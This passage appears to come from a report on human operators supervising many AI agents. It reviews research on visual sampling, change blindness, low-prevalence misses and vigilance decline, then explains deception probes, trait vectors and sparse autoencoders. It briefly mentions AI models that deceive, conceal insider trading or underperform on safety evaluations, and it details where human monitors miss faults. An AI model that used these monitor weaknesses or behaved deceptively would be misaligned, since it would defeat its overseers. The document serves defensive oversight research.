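Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated Senders's six-dial experiment with 86 students. Their eye tracker took 2,000 readings a second, while Senders's film camera had taken 12 pictures a second. The students looked at each dial 0.64*W* + 0.20 times a second, almost exactly as his participants had. They caught about half of the crossings, and the share rose from 47.5 per cent in the first 90-second video to 51.2 per cent in the seventh. A crossing counted as caught only if the student pressed the key within half a second of it, so an operator with several seconds to respond might do better. The students caught 31 per cent of the crossings on the slowest dial and at least 46 per cent on each of the others, which suggests that an operator may be most likely to miss a fault in an agent that rarely does anything.

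The students looked at each dial at irregular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a pointer when it was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and they were also more likely to look at one that was moving fast. Senders had expected something like this, and compared the observer to an adult reading beside a pool while a baby crawls on the grass. The adult looks up sooner if the baby was near the edge at the last look.

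The mathematics of this idea also shows why the 2*W* rule makes sense. Let ρ be the correlation between a signal's value now and its value τ seconds later. If the signal contains all frequencies up to *W* in equal strength, then

ρ = sin(2π*W*τ) / (2π*W*τ),

and the uncertainty about its value τ seconds after a look is σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the signal's standard deviation. For an agent whose state has a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, the uncertainty after one second is 18 per cent of its maximum. After five seconds it is 77 per cent. After ten seconds ρ is zero and the last look is worthless as a guide to the present, and ten seconds is 1/(2*W*), the interval that the rule prescribes.

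People seem to notice a fast pointer out of the corner of the eye. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this with 33 students, who did the task once with a full view and once through a round window that followed their gaze and hid every dial except the one they were looking at. With the window, the share of crossings they caught fell from 46.8 to 31.1 per cent. Some of the drop reflects greater caution, because they also pressed the key less often overall and their false alarms fell from about seven a minute to between three and four. But their gaze also became much less selective, as the increase in looks for each extra hertz of bandwidth fell from 0.47 a second to about 0.1.

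When a screen shows each agent's state in small text, the operator is in much the same position as someone looking through the window, because they have to look directly at the text to read it. A uniquely coloured tile avoids this problem because it pops out even among items that keep changing.

Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined these influences in the SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how much something stands out, effort is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it, expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, and value is what it would cost to miss it. In its simplest form the model adds the terms, with a weight for each:

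attention = *s* × salience − *f* × effort + *x* × expectancy + *v* × value.

Eisma's 2018 experiment illustrates the effort term. When the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, each extra hertz of bandwidth added 1.00 looks a second, and the students caught 52.9 per cent of crossings. When the fast dials were in the corners, which demanded the most eye movement, each extra hertz added 0.44 looks a second, and the students caught 48.1 per cent. The experiment could not separate all four influences, because a dial with a higher bandwidth also moves faster and is therefore more salient.

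These influences can pull an operator's gaze in the wrong direction. An agent that runs software tests may change its display every second and do little harm if it fails, while an agent with access to the payroll may act once an hour. Salience and expectancy both draw the gaze to the test agent, and only value draws it to the payroll agent. Wickens and Jason McCarley therefore advised designers to make important events salient and to place frequently changing sources close together.

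### Thirty agents, or less than one trace

Senders's rule gives an estimate of how many agents one person can follow. Suppose each agent's state has a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, so that its fastest fluctuation takes 20 seconds. Each agent then needs 0.1 fixations a second, and an operator who makes three fixations a second can follow 3 / 0.1 = 30 agents. With 200 agents, the operator would look at each one only once every 67 seconds.

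| Signal | Bandwidth (Hz) | Looks needed per second | Signals one person can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a slowly changing agent | 0.05 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Fastest dial in the six-dial experiments | 0.48 | 0.96 | 3 |
| Trace smoothed to suit one observer | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Trace redrawn at every token, 50 tokens a second | 25 | 50 | None |

Thirty agents is probably too many. If operators looked at agents as often as Eisma's students looked at dials, each agent would get 0.64 × 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.232 looks a second, and an operator making three fixations a second could cover about 13 agents. This estimate is also uncertain, since people with more to watch might look less often at each slow signal. Both figures assume that one fixation is enough to read an agent's state, which may be true of a coloured tile but not of a line of text.

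They also assume that nothing important happens faster than the chosen bandwidth. If an agent takes three seconds to delete a folder and the operator looks at the display every ten seconds, the operator has a 30 per cent chance of looking during the deletion, unless something on the display attracts their gaze in time.

A probe's score for every token changes far too fast for a person to follow. At 50 tokens a second, the score can fluctuate at up to 25 Hz, so following it would take 50 looks a second, about 17 times what one person can manage. If people can also see how fast the signal is moving, the number of looks required halves in theory to 25 a second, which is still far more than a person can manage. A graph of the last minute partly avoids the problem, because one look takes in many past values.

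Otherwise the software has to smooth the trace. Averaging the scores over each second removes most of the fluctuation that the operator could not follow, but it may also hide a fault. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 for three tokens, the average over that second's 50 tokens rises to only 0.06. Showing each second's highest score would preserve the jump but would cause more false alarms. If one harmless token in a hundred gets a high score by chance, independently of the others, about 39 per cent of harmless seconds will contain at least one high score.

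### Keeping track of moving items

The swarm picture that Nardo proposed, in which each agent is a moving particle, raises a further difficulty because people can usually track only about four moving targets at once. Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm introduced the standard test of this ability, multiple object tracking, in 1988. Several identical items appear, and a few flash to mark them as targets. All the items then move about at random, and when they stop, the observer has to identify the targets.

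How many moving items a person can track depends on the items' speed and spacing. George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri found in 2007 that people could track up to eight items if they moved slowly, but only one if they moved very fast. Items that pass close to one another are also easy to confuse. So an operator might follow a handful of suspicious particles through a slow, sparse swarm, but could not track 200. The operator would lose even the handful where particles crowd together.

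Searching for a target among moving items differs from tracking them, and movement does not always make the search harder. *Motion disrupts dynamic visual search for an orientation change* notes that in earlier experiments motion helped, hindered or made no difference, depending on the task. In Johan Hulleman's experiments, people searched for a T among Ls about as efficiently when the letters moved as when they stood still. Performance dropped only when people had to keep track of the moving items.

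Abrupt changes of position cause more trouble. In *New Evidence for Strategic Differences between Static and Dynamic Search Tasks* (Dickinson and Zelinsky, 2013), four people, one of them an author, searched for a T among Ls. The letters stayed in place in the static condition, while in the dynamic condition they all jumped to new positions every 135 milliseconds, with the T staying the same distance from the centre. Each display lasted about two seconds.

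| Display | Letters | Time to find T near centre (ms) | Time to find T far from centre (ms) | Missed near centre | Missed far from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 9 | 812 | 960 | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Static | 17 | 955 | 1,238 | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Dynamic | 9 | 1,162 | 1,532 | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| Dynamic | 17 | 1,324 | 1,652 | 11.9% | 39.4% |

People were slower overall in the dynamic condition than in the static one and missed far more of the distant targets. When there was no T, they reported one on more than 20 per cent of trials in the dynamic condition, compared with about 2 per cent in the static condition. The dynamic displays look easier if judged by search slopes alone, because each extra letter added 18 milliseconds to the search time when the letters jumped and 26 when they did not.

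Their eye movements help explain the misses. Three of the four made about five fixations per static display and only two or three per dynamic one. They tended to stay near the centre and wait for the T to appear close by rather than search for it. The fourth chose to keps his eyes still in both conditions, and he also missed about half of the distant targets in the larger dynamic displays. The person who did best often shifted his gaze to a point between the two distances at which the T could appear, and he missed only 15 per cent of those distant targets.

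A second experiment, with 24 other people, confirmed that where people look while they wait matters. Those who kept their eyes on a point midway between the two distances had a d′ of 2.87, compared with 2.03 for those who looked at the centre. If a fault may appear anywhere on a large screen, an operator has no such point to look at. Each agent should stay in a fixed place on the screen, because software that constantly re-sorts the tiles by risk would encourage operators to stop searching and wait.

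### Predicting which item will become a fault

If each tile showed a probe's latest score, the tiles would stay in place but change colour. Muhl-Richardson, Godwin and colleagues (2018) studied a display much like this in *Individual Differences in Search and Monitoring for Color Targets*. In their first experiment, 16 people watched 108 small squares that each changed colour about three times a second, and clicked any square that reached a target colour. Each trial lasted 40 seconds and had at most two targets, never both at once. An unclicked target lasted about two and a half seconds on average.

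The colours came from a scale of 16. In one condition, each square moved along the scale one step at a time, so it had to pass through neighbouring colours to reach the target colour. In the other, a square could jump up to eight steps, so its current colour didn't indicate whether it was about to become a target. Eye movements showed that people sometimes looked at a square before it became a target, but only when the colours changed in sequence.

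This supports using an ordered colour scale for a probe's score, provided that the score rises gradually before a fault. If an agent goes straight from ordinary work to deleting files, the operator has no earlier change to predict it from.

Prediction can also cause mistakes. In each trial, 12 squares could come close to the target colour, but only 30 of these 480 squares across 40 trials were due to become targets. Anyone who clicked on every square that came close would have been wrong 15 times out of 16. In a later experiment, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues found that prediction could increase false alarms, especially among people who had a low capacity for holding verbal information in mind and found uncertainty hard to tolerate. An operator like this might stop an agent just to end the uncertainty.

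It is also unclear whether looking ahead saves time. *Searching for two categories of target in dynamic visual displays* (2018) reports that predictive monitoring did not speed up responses, and that people did less of it when they had to watch for two kinds of target. An operator usually has to watch for more than two. People also tend to miss rare targets, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reports the same problem on displays that keep moving.

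### Changes that go unnoticed

People can fail to notice even a large change in something they have been watching, which psychologists call change blindness. Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark demonstrated this in 1997 by alternating a photograph with an altered copy, with a blank screen shown for 80 milliseconds between them. People saw the difference almost at once when there was no blank, but with it they took about five seconds to notice a change to something of central interest in the scene and about eleven seconds for something of marginal interest.

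People normally notice a sudden change because it produces a brief signal in the visual system, similar to the signal from movement, which draws their attention to the right place. They do not normally compare the present scene with a detailed memory of the previous one. A blank screen between the two scenes produces such signals everywhere and masks the useful one, so the observer has to examine items one at a time and compare each with what they remember of it. A blink or an eye movement has the same effect, and so can a few blotches that flash elsewhere on the picture without covering the change.

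These interruptions are constant on an operator's screen. If the operator makes three eye movements a second and each takes 40 milliseconds, about one sudden change in eight will happen during an eye movement. Redrawing all 200 tiles at once might hide a change in one of them, much as a blank screen does. Smoothing is also risky, because a tile that fades slowly from grey to red produces no sudden signal.

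Studies of military displays suggest the problem extends beyond photographs. In 2004, Joseph DiVita and colleagues tested people on a simulated naval combat display. Participants had only eight critical contacts to track, but often failed on their first attempt to identify the one that had changed. Paula Durlach, who reviewed the research for monitoring and control systems that same year, warned that operators were especially likely to miss a change when something else distracted them at that moment. She recommended that such systems include tools for detecting changes, so operators would not have to rely on memory and attention. If a tile turned red and stayed red until the operator acknowledged it, the change would still be visible after the blink.

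### Looking at a fault without seeing it

An operator can also miss something that remains in plain view because their attention is on another task, which is called inattentional blindness. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of lung cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

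Radiologists missed the gorilla despite its large size and their expertise. They had no reason to look for a gorilla, which is not a medical finding, so the experiment does not show that they would miss a tumour of the same size. But their position resembles that of an operator who has learned to look for one kind of fault. Someone scanning a transcript for words that a deception probe has coloured red may look straight at a command that deletes the wrong folder and not notice it.

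An operator who reads one agent's log while watching for a faint signal from the others is likely to read more slowly, even when no signal comes, judging by *Effects of monitoring for visual events on distinct components of attention* (Poth, Petersen and colleagues, 2014). In that study, students reported briefly shown letters while also watching for a small cross to brighten. They processed the letters more slowly when they had to watch the cross, even on trials when it did not change, and the slowing was greater when the expected change was faint. The number of letters they could hold in visual memory stayed the same.

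## Rare anomalies and long watches

In most laboratory searches, half of the displays contain a target, so people expect to find one. An operator supervising AI agents may check hundreds of screens without finding a fault, and people search less well when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in pictures made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

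According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists and airport security officers also show the low-prevalence effect, and drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that it occurs even in an easy search for a horizontal line among vertical ones. An operator may therefore miss a rare, uniquely coloured tile more often than its search slope suggests.

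The effect grows as targets become rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. An operator faces a similar problem because faults come in many kinds. Even if one agent action in a hundred were faulty, a particular fault, such as copying a password into a public file, might occur once in ten thousand.

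### Why people miss rare targets

One reason is that people stop searching too soon, as Wolfe's Guided Search model predicts. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each display when targets are rare. In an eye-tracking experiment with targets in 10 per cent of displays, Chad Peltier and Mark Becker found that people had never looked at 76 per cent of the targets they missed.

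*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) presents evidence that some misses happen because people get used to answering "no target" and do so too quickly, even though they have noticed one. They catch many of these errors if they can correct their last answer. This explanation hardly applies to an operator, who does not press a key every time the screen looks normal.

People also adopt a stricter criterion, so they demand more evidence before they report a target. This is sensible if all errors are equally bad. Let *p* be the share of cases that contain a fault. In signal detection theory, the best criterion is the point at which the bias measure β equals

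β = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The table shows the result for an operator with a d′ of 2 when both errors cost the same.

| Share of cases with a fault | Best β | Faults caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |

So if 1 per cent of cases were faulty, an operator who tried to make as few errors as possible would miss nine faults out of ten. If a miss did 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best β would be 1 again, and the operator should accept many more false alarms to catch 84 per cent of the faults. But operators seldom learn on the job how much harm a miss does, though they do learn how rare faults are.

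### Rare faults on a moving display

An operator watching a live display has to keep searching, whereas a radiologist can finish one scan and move on to the next. If stopping early were the main cause of the low-prevalence effect, the effect should shrink on a live display. Mark Becker and colleagues tested this in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024). Their participants searched 24 items for a T or an L, and the other items were shapes halfway between the two letters.

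In the static condition, people saw 240 displays for six seconds each. In the moving condition, items drifted across the screen for 24 minutes. Each took about six seconds to cross, and a new one entered every quarter of a second as an old one left. For the analysis, the researchers divided the session into 240 six-second periods, which the participants could not perceive. A target appeared in either 10 or 40 per cent of the displays or periods. The analysis covered 193 people, who each did one version of the task.

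People detected 48.4 per cent of the more common targets and 43.5 per cent of the rare ones. The gap was about the same in static and moving displays. Overall, they detected 51.6 per cent of targets in static displays and 40.2 per cent in moving ones. They did worst with rare targets in moving displays, detecting 37.3 per cent.

In a second experiment, 115 people looked for Ts and Ls at the same time. One letter appeared in 40 per cent of displays and the other in 10 per cent, so half of the displays contained a target and people had no reason to give up early. They still missed a larger share of the rare letters, and detected only 32.7 per cent of them in moving displays.

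| | Static display | Moving display |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: targets detected | 51.6% | 40.2% |
| First experiment: false alarms | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| First experiment: detections minus false alarms | 33.2% | 38.7% |
| Second experiment: targets detected | 43.1% | 35.1% |
| Second experiment: false alarms | 24.6% | 8.5% |
| Second experiment: detections minus false alarms | 18.5% | 26.6% |

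The false alarms make it hard to say which display was worse. When they are subtracted from the detection rate, people did better with the moving displays in both experiments. In the first experiment, the average rates give a d′ of about 1.9 for moving displays and 0.9 for static ones, with a much stricter criterion for the moving ones. These figures are rough because d′ should be calculated for each person. Becker and colleagues accept that the lower detection rate with moving displays probably reflects caution rather than poorer sensitivity. But that caution would still leave about six in ten faults undetected, which does not help an operator whose agent is deleting files.

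Becker and colleagues attribute the low-prevalence effect to a higher activation threshold. In their account, the visual system activates each item according to how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target. People inspect only items whose activation exceeds a threshold, which rises when targets are rare. They then run out of items to inspect in a static display and stop early, while in a moving display they let items pass without inspecting them. The targets people detected in the moving displays were concentrated near the upper centre of the screen, which suggests that people watched one region and waited for items to enter it.

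The account fits the results, but Becker and colleagues did not measure the threshold or track anyone's eyes. The participants worked at home, so some may have looked away from the screen.

Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, used displays closer to a wall of agent tiles, because the items stayed in place and changed colour. In their first experiment, 44 students watched 35 discs whose colours kept changing. A disc turned green 60 times in one 15-minute session and 10 times in the other, and the students had two seconds to press a key before it changed again. When there were only 10 green discs, the students missed a larger share of them and responded more slowly, but did not make significantly fewer false alarms.

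Chan and Chan tested whether the students had been less alert in the quieter session. They asked another group to search for vertical bars among rotating ones and also report when the whole screen briefly dimmed. These sessions lasted seven minutes and contained either 42 targets or 7. People again missed more of the rare targets, but they noticed the dimming about equally well in both sessions. So neither a short watch nor staying alert prevents the low-prevalence effect.

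Chan and Chan conclude that when there is only one kind of target, rarity mainly affects how people judge an item after they find it. Becker and colleagues think that rarity also affects which items people inspect. Chan and Chan's main evidence is that rarity slowed responses by about the same amount when people searched 4 items as when they searched 12. But rarity increased misses more with 12 items, which would fit Becker's account. Chan and Chan attribute this to the very low miss rates with 4 items, 9 per cent for rare targets and 6 per cent for frequent ones, which left little room for a difference.

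Not every experiment on changing displays has found the effect. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues varied how often squares reached a target colour and found no difference in accuracy. They suggested that targets may have been on the screen too briefly in both conditions for a difference to appear.

### The decline during a watch

Rarity causes misses from early in a watch. Detection also declines as the watch goes on, a separate problem called the vigilance decrement. In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second and occasionally made a double jump. Observers watched it for two hours and pressed a button when they saw a double jump. Detections fell by 10 per cent in the first half-hour and declined more slowly after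 that (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023, *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*).

According to Guidetti and colleagues, the decline typically begins within 15 minutes, and in demanding tasks it can begin after 8. They also describe an experiment with a task similar to an AI operator's. Twenty military and civilian network defenders memorised three suspicious combinations of internet address and port, then watched for them while monitoring a graph of network traffic for values above a red line. They worked in four 40-minute sessions, and their performance began to decline in under 20 minutes. The task was much simpler than real network defence, where analysts may work ten-hour days.

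Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point out that average performance drops steeply at first and then more slowly, but that individuals rarely follow this pattern. A manager therefore cannot use the average curve to predict when a particular operator will start missing faults.

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline is largely a product of the laboratory, where someone else imposes a dull task of no consequence. One study gives this some support, as it found that people reading mammograms did not lose sensitivity over time. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. Supervising agents seems closer to these tasks than to mammography, because the operator has to wait for something to happen.

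*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that people in vigilance experiments look for signals that soon disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals persist. This is another reason to keep a faulty agent's tile red until the operator acknowledges it.

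### Worse perception or more caution?

Detections can fall during a watch because d′ falls or because the criterion becomes stricter. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the dispute over which explanation is correct to 1963, when Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published results showing a stricter criterion, and Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor published results showing a lower d′.

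Raja Parasuraman proposed in the 1970s that d′ falls only when events come quickly, no more than about 2.5 seconds apart, and observers must compare each event with a standard they hold in memory. In one of his experiments, some people listened for a tone within bursts of noise, so each burst contained everything they needed. Others listened to a series of tones for one that was slightly louder than usual. Over the session, d′ fell only when people had to judge loudness and the tones came 30 times a minute rather than 15. The criterion became stricter in every condition.

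By this rule, an AI operator is at high risk. If 200 agents each change state every ten seconds, the screen shows 20 changes a second, and the operator must remember how each agent normally behaves. A later review by Judi See and colleagues, which combined 138 conditions from 42 studies, found that d′ fell in a much wider range of tasks.

But some of these losses may not be real. Suppose an observer's d′ is 3 throughout a watch, and the criterion moves from 2.5 to 3 standard deviations above the average harmless event. The hit rate falls from 69 to 50 per cent. With 100 harmless events in each half of the watch, the expected number of false alarms falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so there may well be none in either half. A researcher who then assumes the same small false-alarm rate for both halves will calculate that d′ has fallen by

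z(0.69) − z(0.50) ≈ 0.5,

although only the criterion has changed.

David Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to watch for words that named four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which were easy to mistake for targets and so produced false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and to these similar words, the criterion still became stricter, but the loss of d′ disappeared. Other researchers disputed how far this result applied. Klein and Feltmate conclude that apparent losses of d′ can be artefacts, but that not all of them should be dismissed.

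An operator who is daydreaming neither reports faults nor raises false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with a lower d′. When researchers reanalysed a large set of results with a method that separates such lapses from d′, they found evidence of lapses rather than a loss of d′. This affects the choice of remedy, because a brighter signal may not help an operator who is not paying attention.

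### Tired or bored

The decline has two main explanations. According to depletion accounts, monitoring is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. Some experiments support this, finding a steeper decline in harder tasks and in people who have lost sleep. According to mind-wandering accounts, monitoring is so dull that people turn their attention to their own thoughts. This fits evidence that people report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on and sometimes do better when the task becomes more varied or engaging.

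Operators need less to do if watching exhausts them, but more if it bores them. One study found that performance declined at low and high workloads but not at a medium one. Hemmerich and colleagues caution that this result does not always replicate. They also report that rewards during a watch improve performance, but only briefly. Any recovery without rest is hard to explain by simple depletion, unless people keep a reserve that they use only when it seems worthwhile.

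In a third account, the mental resource stays constant, but people lose control over where they direct it. In a related account, they keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will be enough. Even jumping spiders respond less as a task goes on, and caffeine reduces this decline, so human boredom is unlikely to be the full explanation.

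Expectation may explain the stricter criterion. People often begin a session expecting more targets than there are, and report fewer as they learn the real rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. An operator trained on exercises full of faults could therefore become more reluctant to report them after a few quiet days at work.

### Watching automation that usually works

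People can miss the failures of an agent that usually behaves well because they trust it, as well as because the failures are rare. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions. The participants had to step in when the system missed one. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability detected far fewer of the system's failures than the others did. The researchers called this complacency.

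When monitoring the automation was the only task, the difference disappeared and people detected failures very well. They may have done poorly when they had other tasks because they gave those tasks more attention, which is reasonable when the automation seems dependable. Someone who supervises agents while answering messages or writing code is in much the same position.

Molloy and Parasuraman studied people who monitored an automated system for a single failure. Chan and Chan cite this work as evidence that detection can decline within ten minutes, even in a simple monitoring task. A single failure is hard to detect because the operator has no earlier failures to learn from.

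In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (2021), Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich separated the effect of monitoring for rare events from general tiredness. People watched dots move along marked paths towards an object in the centre of the screen, and had to press a button if a dot failed to turn away. In one condition, half of the relevant dots failed to turn, and in the other only 6 per cent did. Each condition lasted about 30 minutes.

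When failures were frequent, misses fell from 29 per cent in the first block to about 17 per cent later on. When failures were rare, misses rose from 40 per cent to 76 per cent in the last block. The 76 per cent figure is uncertain because each block lasted just under two minutes and contained only two failures per person, but the gap between the conditions grew steadily. General tiredness cannot explain this, since sessions were equally long in both conditions.

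### What helps

Supervisors can insert artificial faults among the real events, which makes faults seem more common. Because supervisors know which faults are artificial, they can tell operators immediately whether they caught them. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets. In that condition, long stretches with rare targets and no feedback were broken up by short bursts with frequent targets and feedback. False alarms also rose, which suggests that people adopted a looser criterion for reporting a target, though this may be what an operator needs if a miss would do serious harm.

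Adding more targets is not enough. In one of Chan and Chan's experiments, people looked for green bars and vertical bars in the same session, with 60 targets of one kind and 10 of the other. They missed more of whichever kind was rarer, even though targets appeared about five times a minute. Artificial faults should therefore resemble the faults that matter, which is difficult when nobody knows what form a fault will take.

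Artificial faults also take up the operator's time. Raising the share of faults from 1 to 10 per cent in a stream of 1,000 real actions would require 100 artificial faults, ten for every real one. On a long shift, supervisors could run occasional bursts of practice while a colleague covers the live screen. For a watch of a few minutes, a burst just before it starts makes more sense, but this is an inference from Wolfe's result, and the benefit may not last.

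Feedback may also change what people count as a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the low-prevalence effect with the tendency to label more borderline cases as targets when clear ones become rare. An operator with this tendency would stop too many harmless agents. Motivation may also matter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that both helped, but Mackworth found that urging observers to be especially attentive did not prevent the decline over a watch.

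Short shifts and breaks are better remedies for that decline. In Mackworth's studies, a half-hour break, feedback or even a telephone call reduced or eliminated it. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced it. Since the decline often begins within 15 minutes, operators who monitor all day need frequent relief. Such relief is of little use for a five-minute watch, but Chan and Chan found that people miss rare targets more often even in seven-minute sessions. After each handover, the new operator also has to learn what the agents are doing.

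In principle, a second observer helps at any length of watch. If two people each miss 30 per cent of faults independently, both will miss only 9 per cent. However, Wolfe's seven attempts included pairs of searchers working together, who did not find more rare targets. When two people watch the same screen, their misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because they see the same weak signals and both have a low expectation of a fault. In breast screening, where a second person commonly reads each image, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading.

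Dividing the screen between two operators may help more. If each watched 100 tiles instead of 200, at 25 milliseconds per tile, they would find a fault in an average of 2.9 seconds rather than 5.4. This would help from the first minute, but only one person would be watching each tile.

Finally, software might predict a lapse and warn the operator. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields of participants' brains and trained a program to estimate from them how far a dot was from the centre. Participants were more likely to miss the dot when the program estimated the distance poorly. The quality of the estimates predicted misses with 59 per cent accuracy more than a second before the person had to act, and with about 65 per cent accuracy as that moment approached. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

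That is too weak to rely on. If an operator missed one event in ten and the prediction were 65 per cent accurate for both hits and misses, only about one warning in six would precede a real miss. The method also requires knowing which object matters and where it is heading, and an operator looking for an unknown fault knows neither. Eye tracking is more practical at a desk. In the study of network defenders, blinking, eyelid closure and pupil size changed as performance declined. A supervisor might use such signs to decide when to relieve someone on a long shift, but they develop too slowly to help with a single judgement within a watch of a few minutes.

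## Showing a model's internal state to a person

The calculations for 200 tiles assumed that a faulty agent's tile turns red at the right moment. In most of Nardo's displays, a number computed from the model's activations would determine when that happens. An operator who sees only the colour depends on every step between the activations and the screen working correctly.

### From activations to a colour

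A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, or vector, *h*. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, a model used in one of the studies below, each vector has 5,120 numbers. A probe's weighted sum, written here as *w* · *h* + *b*, can take any value, so researchers usually apply the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

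*s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Suppose *h* had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −0.5. The sum would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the score would be σ(1.0), or 0.73.

Instead of averaging the scores over each second, the software can smooth them with a running average,

*m*ₜ = *αs*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*m*ₜ₋₁,

in which each new score gets a weight of *α* and the previous average gets the rest. If *α* is 0.1 and the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average passes 0.5 after seven tokens, or 0.14 seconds at 50 tokens a second. A jump that lasts one token moves the average by only 0.1.

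The software then turns the smoothed score into a colour or the length of a bar. Because the logistic function compresses extreme values, a display that follows the score directly hides differences between strong cases and exaggerates differences between doubtful ones. Sums of 4 and 8 give scores of 0.98 and almost exactly 1, which look identical on the screen, while sums of −1 and 1 give 0.27 and 0.73, which look very different.

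An operator may also read a bar marked "90%" as a 90 per cent chance of deception. That would be correct only if deception were as common in real use as in the probe's training examples. If half of the examples were deceptive but only 1 per cent of real responses are, a score of 0.9 that is well calibrated on the examples means a chance of about 8 per cent.

### Trait vectors and learned features

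A probe is not the only way to find a meaningful direction among the activations. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used trait vectors to predict a chatbot's personality from the instructions its designer had written. For empathy, they told the model Llama 3.2 3B to respond with compassion in some runs and with detachment in others. They averaged its activations over each set of responses and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the trait vector, *v*. If *a* is the activation vector at the last token of the designer's instructions, the trait score is

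*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖,

where ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. The score measures how far *a* extends in the direction of *v*. With *a* = (2, 1) and *v* = (3, 4), it is (6 + 4)/5 = 2.

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had another model write instructions that called for five levels of each trait. The intended level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It explained a little over half for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree) and only 34 per cent for hallucination. Shorter instructions also produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning. If a display draws every trait in the same style, the user can't tell from it that the hallucination score is much less reliable than the empathy score.

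Probes and trait vectors can show only properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that looks for properties without being told what they are. It learns to rewrite *h* as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

*f* = ReLU(*Eh* + *c*), and *h* ≈ *Df* + *d*.

*E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, *c* and *d* are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards the network for reproducing *h* accurately while keeping most entries in *f* at zero. Each entry in *f* is called a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognisable thing, such as apologies or computer passwords. Researchers can browse such features on Neuronpedia, an open platform that Karny and colleagues describe.

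The network's features come without labels, so someone has to study the texts that activate a feature and guess what they have in common, and the guess may be wrong. There are also far too many features to fit on one screen, so someone would again have to choose in advance which ones a live display shows.

### How well deception probes work

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a deception probe on simple facts. They instructed the model to be honest in half of the examples and deceptive in the other half, and the probe learned to distinguish the two. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and explains why it can work. Because the response is identical in both cases and stops before it becomes true or false, as in "The blue whale is the...", the probe has to use the model's internal state.

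Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Goldowsky-Dill's probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations.

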